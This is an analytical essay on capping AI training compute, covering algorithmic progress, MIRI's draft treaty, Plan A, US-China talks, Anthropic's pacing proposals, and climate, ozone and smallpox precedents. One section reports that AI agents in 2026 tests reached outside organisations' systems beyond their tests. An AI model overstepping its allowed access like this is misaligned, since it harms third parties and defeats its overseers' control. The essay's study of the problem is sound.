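Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries and found that delay costs more than any other outside factor they considered. A one-year delay in the United States would take about $543 million off a lifetime value of about $10 billion, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. It would drop the United States to fifth place, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The model covers permits and power supply, and a data centre of this size is too small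 for frontier training. But a ban on a training run costs a developer more than a delay, so it would presumably create a stronger incentive to go abroad.

Whether developers could avoid a cap by going abroad depends on how a government writes it. A limit on training inside the country's borders would give developers a reason to train abroad. The November rule instead applies to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in a restricted country, wherever the chips are, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A domestic cap could use the same test, and an American company could then escape it only by moving its headquarters or selling itself to a foreign owner. Rented sites abroad would still be harder to inspect than domestic ones.

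### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Even a cap that nobody evades gets looser, because developers learn to do more with the same number of operations. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. A common estimate is 3, and Egan's figure, a halving every eight months, is nearly the same. Epoch AI has also estimated 6, with a wide range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for strict limits on AI, puts the factor at 16 to 60 for catch-up, where later developers match a capability that somebody has already reached.

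The table applies these factors to Miotti's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute.

| Yearly factor | Months until 10^24 FLOP achieves what 2 × 10^25 did at the start | Ceiling needed after two years to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6 | 20 | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 16 | 13 | 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 60 | 9 | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP |

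OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Even by the slowest estimate, developers could have trained an equally capable model within a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2025.

The fastest rate can't continue for long, because within two years it would let a developer use a seventh of GPT-2's compute to match a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today. The catch-up figures presumably include gains that followers make by copying a stronger model. If both countries capped their developers, there would be less to copy, and the slower estimates would be a better guide. If only the follower's country had a cap, the faster estimates would apply.

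To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to cut the compute cap by a factor of between 9 and 3,600 over two years. A law with a fixed schedule would almost certainly cut it by the wrong amount, and a regulator with discretion would need good measurements of what new models can do.

### How many innovations would a cap have stopped?

Developers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. Peter Barnett tested this idea for MIRI in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model. For each one, he estimated the number of operations used in the original experiments and the speed of the hardware that ran them.

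Some major advances needed very little compute. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training whole models. Some of these nine still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

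Barnett then asked how many innovations would have been possible under a cap. A cap on total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. Both caps are very tight, since eight H100s running at full speed for three days perform as many operations as it took to train GPT-2.

His FLOP cap also covers all the compute a researcher uses in a given period, so a cap on each training run, like Miotti's, would have stopped fewer innovations than these figures suggest.

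Stopping half of the innovations might still slow progress. If every innovation contributed equally and nobody found a way to reach the lost ones with less compute, progress would fall from 3 times a year to about 1.7 times. The 20-fold gain in the table would then take about five and a half years instead of 33 months. Barnett doesn't estimate how much each innovation contributed, and he expects researchers to use compute more sparingly if it became scarce.

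His figures could also be too low. He counts only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts, follow-up tests at larger scale and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He also excludes post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, where companies are spending more compute. The operations used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP and a thousand H100s. A cap at that level could then slow progress noticeably.

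Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for the experiments. The controls can still stop rivals from using the resulting algorithms at the largest scale, which may be why Chinese models are close behind but not level.

### Who reaches a capability first, and who gets it later

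Better algorithms also change how many developers can reach a given level. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where i is the money spent on training, fₕ converts money into operations and fₐ converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, with two effects. In the access effect, a fixed performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. In the performance effect, a fixed budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

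Pilz and colleagues infer that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of the largest spenders and spread later. The way risks combine may therefore change as a capability spreads. The frontier rule describes the risk well when only one developer has the capability. Once fifty have it, the risks from their separate accidents and thefts add up, or the danger depends on the least careful developer. An American cap would delay the start of this process, but it would do little about the danger from developers it didn't cover once a capability had spread.

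Pilz and colleagues don't discuss how a cap changes the model. If every developer has to stop at B operations, none can exceed fₐ(B), however much money they have. But chips keep getting cheaper, so more developers can afford B. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a capability that costs $100 million today will cost about $1.3 million in three years. A worldwide cap would hold back the leaders while many other developers caught up. These newcomers add no danger under the frontier rule, but each one adds to it under the additive rule, and any of them could be the careless one under the weakest-link rule.

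Whether followers catch up without a cap depends on the metric, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the leader's effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows tenfold each year and the follower's grows threefold, with both starting at 1.

| Measure of capability | Leader and follower after 1 year | Leader and follower after 5 years |
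|---|---|---|
| Bounded: 1 − 1/C | 90% and 67% | 99.999% and 99.6% |
| Unbounded: log₁₀ C | 1 and 0.5 | 5 and 2.4 |

After five years, the follower has almost caught up on the bounded measure but is further behind than ever on the unbounded one. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes on a bounded measure. Under mild conditions, it closes on an unbounded measure only if that measure grows more slowly than log log C, which itself grows extremely slowly.

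The relevant measure for caps is harm. If models that help people make pathogens get little more dangerous once they can reliably guide someone through making a known one, other countries will eventually reach the leader's level of danger, and every country's cap will matter. If danger keeps growing as models carry out longer and more difficult cyberattacks, the leading country's models will remain the most dangerous, and its cap will keep its value. Biological danger could level off while cyber danger keeps growing.

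### Models that anyone can download

Many Chinese developers, and some American ones, publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. A domestic cap on training does not stop residents from downloading a foreign model trained with more compute than the cap allows.

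The lag can be longer for dangerous skills than for general ability. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and soon published its weights. According to Heffernan, a joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3 was significantly behind the latest American frontier models in cyber capabilities. A cap in the United States would give lagging developers time to close that gap, but for now the strongest systems for cyberattacks are American, and their developers can monitor who uses them.

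*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models what a developer achieves by keeping weights private. Withholding delays only the people who have no other way to get a similar model. In the baseline, which uses assumed rather than measured rates, well-funded attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and scattered defenders after 1.43 years. After one year, about 61 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have one, so publication would have helped the defenders slightly more. Amateurs with no other route would gain the most from publication, which is the main argument against it.

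By the same reasoning, a national cap on developers who publish their weights would delay amateurs everywhere, but only until another country published a comparable model. Under Commey's assumptions, it would delay a state or a well-funded criminal group much less. A cap also has no effect on models already published, because their weights can't be recalled.

### Whose systems have reached across borders

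In 2026, AI agents that leading American developers were testing reached other organisations' computer systems, which were outside the tests. These incidents are the nearest thing to observed cross-border harm from frontier AI development, though they were far smaller than the modelled catastrophes. They appear to favour the frontier rule, or an additive rule in which the largest developers contribute most, because the harm came from the leading countries and companies.

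The public record is biased, however, because leading developers run more tests for dangerous abilities and disclose more of what goes wrong. If leaders and followers each caused ten incidents, and leaders disclosed eight of theirs and followers two, the record would attribute 80 per cent of incidents to the leaders, although each group caused half. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, which would make a lack of reported incidents from China weak evidence of safety.

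The incidents also happened after training, while the agents were using tools in tests. A compute cap would have helped only indirectly, by keeping the agents less capable. Isolating the tests better would have addressed the problem directly, and a careful developer could have done this at any level of compute.

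## Separate and joint limits in other fields, and agreements proposed for AI

No government has capped its own developers' compute, so nobody has observed how rivals respond to such a cap, but governments have limited other dangers that cross borders. Carbon emissions and ozone-depleting chemicals are additive risks, because every tonne adds to the harm regardless of who releases it. Smallpox was close to a weakest-link risk, because the last country with the disease could reinfect the others.

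### Carbon: pledges that nobody enforces

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own pledge to cut emissions and faces no penalty for missing it. These pledges are the closest global equivalent to uncoordinated caps, although governments choose them with the shared goal of keeping warming well below 2°C.

The UN Environment Programme compares countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement with the agreement's temperature goal every year. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* found that if every government kept its pledges, global emissions in 2035 would be about 15 per cent below their 2019 level. Limiting warming to 2°C requires a cut of 35 per cent, and limiting it to 1.5°C requires 55 per cent. Current policies also fall short of the pledges, and point to 2.8°C of warming, compared with 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments met them. These figures include the pledge of the United States,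 which left the agreement in January 2026.

When one country cuts its carbon emissions, some of the reduction is offset by higher emissions elsewhere, because factories move or lower demand makes fuel cheaper for other countries. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, pooled 25 modelling studies and found that this leakage averaged 14 per cent of the original cut, with most estimates between 5 and 25 per cent. The average fell to 6 per cent when the models included a charge on the carbon in imports.

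Observed leakage is harder to estimate. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no evidence of leakage in trade flows after the European Union began its permit market, but permits were cheap for much of that time and exposed industries got many of them free. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for richer countries. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, found that those countries' imports from countries without targets came to contain about 8 per cent more carbon. A one-sided limit on carbon therefore shifts some emissions abroad, but most of the domestic cut still reduces global emissions.

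Penalties in climate agreements have done little to change governments' incentives. Canada, for example, left the Kyoto Protocol after overshooting its target. Cheaper alternatives to fossil fuels have done more. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from new solar plants cost about 90 per cent less in 2023 than in 2010, so a country can now cut emissions out of self-interest. The European Union has also begun to charge importers of steel, cement and a few other goods for their carbon. It deducts any carbon price already paid abroad, so an exporting country that sets its own price keeps the revenue.

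A compute cap could leak in the same way if developers trained their models abroad. But while a country that burns less coal makes coal cheaper for other countries, a country that leads in AI and slows down gives its followers less to copy. Leakage from an American cap could therefore be negative, at least until China caught up.

A fixed carbon pledge also stays about as strict over time, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much damage whichever year it is emitted, whereas a fixed cap in FLOP gets looser every year.

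### Ozone: a trade ban and a fund

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 without waiting for an agreement. World production fell for several years and then rose again as other uses grew. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs and later required them to end it.

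The United States would have gained from complying with the Montreal Protocol even if no other country had. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reproduces official American estimates from the time, which put the cost to the country at $21 billion either way. The benefit to the country was about $3.6 trillion if other countries also complied, mostly from avoided skin cancers, and about $1.4 trillion if it complied alone. This resembles Ana and Ben's street when each log does £13 of harm at home. Complying alone would still have given the United States only 38 per cent of the benefit it would get if others complied too.

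Other countries had less to gain, and the protocol changed their incentives in two ways. First, members could not trade the controlled chemicals with outsiders, so staying outside became less attractive with each new member. In Barrett's pollution model it becomes more attractive, because outsiders benefit from every country that joins. Second, developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members set up a fund to pay their additional cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out against the original terms. Rich countries have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund, and every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol.

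The protocol's expert panels review the science at least every four years. Members can then speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds those who voted against it.

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trading CFCs with countries outside the agreement is the part that would carry over best to compute. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, as a few now make the most advanced AI chips, so a country outside an agreement would struggle to supply itself. The rest of the comparison is less encouraging. Chemical companies could sell substitutes that did nearly the same job, but no known substitute for frontier training is as useful and much safer. Some people also think advanced AI could decide a war, which no one expected of CFCs.

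Cheating on CFC limits also leaves a trace in the air. Montzka and colleagues (2018) reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Rigby and colleagues (2019) then used measurements from stations in Korea and Japan to attribute roughly half of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. Detection still took about six years, and a secret AI training run would leave no such trace for other countries to measure.

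### Smallpox: help for the countries least able to act

When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was still endemic in about 30 countries and killed around two million people a year. Rich countries had eliminated it at home but kept vaccinating their citizens and checking travellers because one infected visitor could bring it back. The United States alone spent about $150 million a year on these precautions.

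The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $300 million, roughly a third of it from international donors. Even if the United States had paid for all of it, two years of savings on precautions against the disease would have covered the cost. Outside help also made it cheaper for the poorest countries to act. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States sent money and staff, although the two were Cold War rivals. Freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat, and a new forked needle let the same amount of vaccine protect about four times as many people. Teams then switched from trying to vaccinate everybody to tracing each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

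The smallpox campaign is good evidence for helping the least able countries when everyone's safety depends on them. A worried government could likewise give safety methods and security training to careless AI developers abroad. But no government wanted to keep smallpox, so aid only had to overcome poverty and weak health services. Aid would do little about a country that takes risks because it wants to win. Sharing safety research could also help a rival, because some of it makes AI models more capable, whereas smallpox vaccine couldn't help anyone build a weapon.

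Eradication also had an end point. After the last outbreak, no poor country had to keep bearing the burden of restraint. Under a compute agreement, cheaper chips and better algorithms would keep allowing new developers to enter, and these might be the least careful.

### A draft treaty with one ceiling for everyone

These cases suggest that a joint limit on compute has to bind the least careful developer, even one in a country that has not signed. The agreement also has to compensate countries that lose by joining, and the limit has to tighten as algorithms improve.

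The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose estimates of algorithmic progress were among the fastest in the previous section. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues believe that one such system, built anywhere, would threaten everybody. This extreme form of the frontier rule is why they want the same ceiling for every country, regardless of what each stands to gain or what it fears.

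| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| Cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

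The ceiling is the same as Miotti's and about a third of the compute DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, and officials could exempt work such as medical AI or self-driving cars.

The limit on clusters supports the limit on operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Governments would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into declared sites, and would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would use cameras and power measurements, and could rerun a company's declared work to check that its declaration was true. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify.

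#### Hidden chips and countries outside the treaty

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect detection to be difficult below 100. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden chips would pass the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in 12 days, and 100 would pass it in about four months. But 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the scale of recent frontier models. Inspectors would therefore be much better at stopping a run of that size than at enforcing the ceiling. The gap between the ceiling and 10^26 FLOP is a useful margin, as long as algorithms don't improve much.

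Like the Montreal Protocol, the draft would restrict trade with countries outside the coalition. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines. But if a country still worked towards superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to disrupting the project by other means. Scher and colleagues want to go beyond the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Although that treaty has 191 members, India, Pakistan and Israel got nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea got them after leaving.

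The draft is therefore meant to bind the least careful developer, and the chip supply gives its members leverage. It is less clear whether members would attack a data centre in a nuclear-armed state, because Barrett's doubt about the credibility of trade penalties applies even more strongly to force.

#### Who pays, and who can tighten

The draft offers much less to those who lose from it. Countries that join may own chips and use existing AI, and could receive security guarantees and access to computing facilities. That might be enough for a country without frontier developers. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead and that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but the draft includes no payment in return. They rely on leaders coming to believe that the danger is large enough for the United States to gain by joining,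 as it did with the ozone agreement.

Scher and colleagues take improving algorithms more seriously than most other advocates of caps do. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then in about two and a half years a single H100 could do what 16 do now, and inspectors can't watch every chip. Their draft therefore bans research into better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so interviews and whistleblowers could reveal much of it. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Governments would also find this ban the hardest part to verify, since Barnett's figures show that many past innovations needed little compute.

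The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the compute thresholds at once if waiting would be dangerous. After 30 days, the change would lapse unless both the United States and China supported it. The less worried government would decide whether the thresholds stayed lower, as it does under the weakest-link rule. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, other countries can outvote a reluctant one.

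The draft reverses the rule for individual training runs. Both countries' inspectors have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so the more worried government could refuse them all and in effect lower the ceiling a hundredfold without the confident country's agreement. But either government could also block the other's projects for commercial reasons, which neither would be likely to accept for long.

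### Plan A: slow down together, then pause

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal that would let both countries take their time without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

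Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A lets AI advance a long way before a pause. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), an unsigned online summary, describes rapid growth in the early 2030s and a pause in the middle of the decade, when models match human geniuses. Researchers would use the pause to work out how to keep such systems to their intended goals. Millions of these systems would then go into use.

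Governments would keep more of their independence under the deal described in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what it was doing. The deal would start with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Countries could therefore set a joint limit through national caps, without a world regulator, provided they agreed on the caps and could verify them.

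Plan A relies on about 99 per cent of AI compute being in large data centres that governments can declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The remaining compute is the weak point, because 1 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025 was about 170,000 H100-equivalents. Plan A's defenders answer that a covert project with smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

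That answer is convincing while the open projects are advancing, but in a pause they stop. In Gan's takeoff model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a covert project with 1 per cent of the open projects' compute would move at a tenth of their speed. If it started level with them, it would make as much progress during a five-year pause as they used to make in six months. Because models would already be extremely capable when the pause began, six months of progress might matter a great deal.

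Plan A deals better with the growing stock of chips, which ended cooperation in Gan's agreement game after 19 months. Under Plan A, chips installed after the deal could be destroyed if it collapsed. Each country might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the two countries might build their new data centres in third countries, with American sites in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. Once its new chips were destroyed, a government that broke the deal would have little more compute than it had at the beginning. The threat works only if each side believes the other could and would carry it out.

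Plan A gives the money from its permit auctions to citizens. This may help a government win support at home, but it doesn't compensate a country for giving up its lead. The plan pauses at a level of capability instead of a number of FLOP, so it doesn't need a ceiling that falls every year as algorithms improve. But the two governments would have to agree on what their models could do, and each would have a reason to understate what its own models could do.

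Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the proposal as slowing everything down, because people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Critics who want faster progress reject the premise that superintelligence would be so dangerous. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group was "not exactly de-growthers" and that people could enjoy the growth only if they avoided the risks.

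### What governments have agreed

Neither government has moved towards a limit of this kind. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The state-run Global Times called the idea an American attempt to hold back China's AI. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that AI needed careful management but that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

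President Xi Jinping is more favourable to international rules, but he has not offered to slow down either. He has promoted open-source AI and promised to help developing countries build their own capabilities. That would share the benefits more widely, which a fair agreement might need. It would also increase the number of developers any later cap had to cover.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September, calls for companies to have internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to oversee safety. It doesn't limit the speed of development or the size of training runs, so it contains no limit that could be tightened later. It includes no Chinese developers and provides no payments. It would help a future cap mainly by giving auditors experience inside the companies that the cap would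 restrict.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that a new dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents, but would continue to compete (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

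Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had also agreed on minimum guardrails, but this remains unconfirmed. Washington had tightened its rules on advanced chips just before the meeting, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the chip dispute was still unresolved. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

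An alert channel does much less than a cap, but it could make a cap easier to achieve. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint depends on each side learning quickly what the other has done. But a channel for accidents does not reveal secret progress, and a government that has just broken a promise is unlikely to use the channel.

Chips are also the most obvious thing the United States could offer China in return for a limit, because China has too few of them. But they would be an awkward side payment, since China could use them to train larger models if the agreement failed. The United States would therefore want to place them in monitored sites or keep a way to disable them, as Plan A suggests.

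### What companies propose

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan starts with outside evaluators who have the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments.

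Amodei does not want AI development to halt or China to take the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on chip sales to China and measures against the theft and unauthorised copying of American models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a proposal for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for a speed limit. According to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a stronger one.

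Such a rule would limit the number of generations in a year. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four a year and a 60-day wait about six. Better algorithms could not shorten the wait, which is an advantage over a ceiling in FLOP, but they could make each generation a bigger step. The rule also would not limit the compute used for each generation. Amodei's other proposals, which would tie further progress to safety standards, would have to address both gaps.

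On the three tests, this legislation would bind every frontier developer in the United States and none abroad. A company that slowed down would not need compensation for falling behind its American rivals, since they would have to slow down too. Like a national cap, it would stop the race among American developers, but diplomacy or export controls would have to address the race with foreign ones. Some critics consider this far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

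### Should one country move first?

The American spray-can ban of 1978 is a useful precedent for acting before other countries do. It reduced the danger to the ozone layer for a while, and it left the United States and its chemical companies wanting others to accept the same limits. Without the later Montreal Protocol, growth in other uses of the chemicals would have cancelled the gain. The economic case for an American compute cap is similar, because acting alone could delay the danger from AI even if it couldn't end it.

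Estimates differ on how much time a pause would provide. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and that a joint pause by the two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Lifland and colleagues guess that the Chinese would take about a year to catch up, rather than six months. How much a government could accomplish in a year would depend heavily on whether it already had inspectors and a treaty text ready.

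Amodei makes a different argument for moving first, which he calls the race to the top. A company that adopts a good practice attracts staff who care about it, and competitors copy the practice to keep up. There is some evidence for this. After Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI soon said it would do the same. But admitting evaluators is a small burden compared with slowing down, so this doesn't show that a rival would copy a delay.

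Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has also delayed its next model, by six weeks, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Six weeks is about a fifth of the estimated six-and-a-half-month gap between American and Chinese models. Anthropic will lose real ground if nobody else slows down, but the delay is too short to learn much about how rivals react.

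Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the announcement was only partly new. Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on stronger ones, but safety work is exempt and the company itself decides what counts as safety work. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects more fundamentally that a company that stays in front to set an example also pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei himself accepts that a company can set an example from second place.

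The usual objection to one country capping itself first is that a hostile rival would then win. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a Chinese lead would involve, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when industry, energy and alliances also matter. If a short lead is worth little, the leader risks less by capping itself first. Amodei fears that a short lead is worth a lot, and this disagreement matters more to the case for a one-sided cap than exactly how many months the cap would gain.

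A first mover also has to let its rival see that it has slowed down, or the rival has no reason to respond. Amodei proposes using the embedded evaluators for this, and names METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, as a possible one. METR might well convince OpenAI that Anthropic was keeping its word, but the Chinese government would probably want its own inspectors, which is why the MIRI draft places officials from both countries on site.
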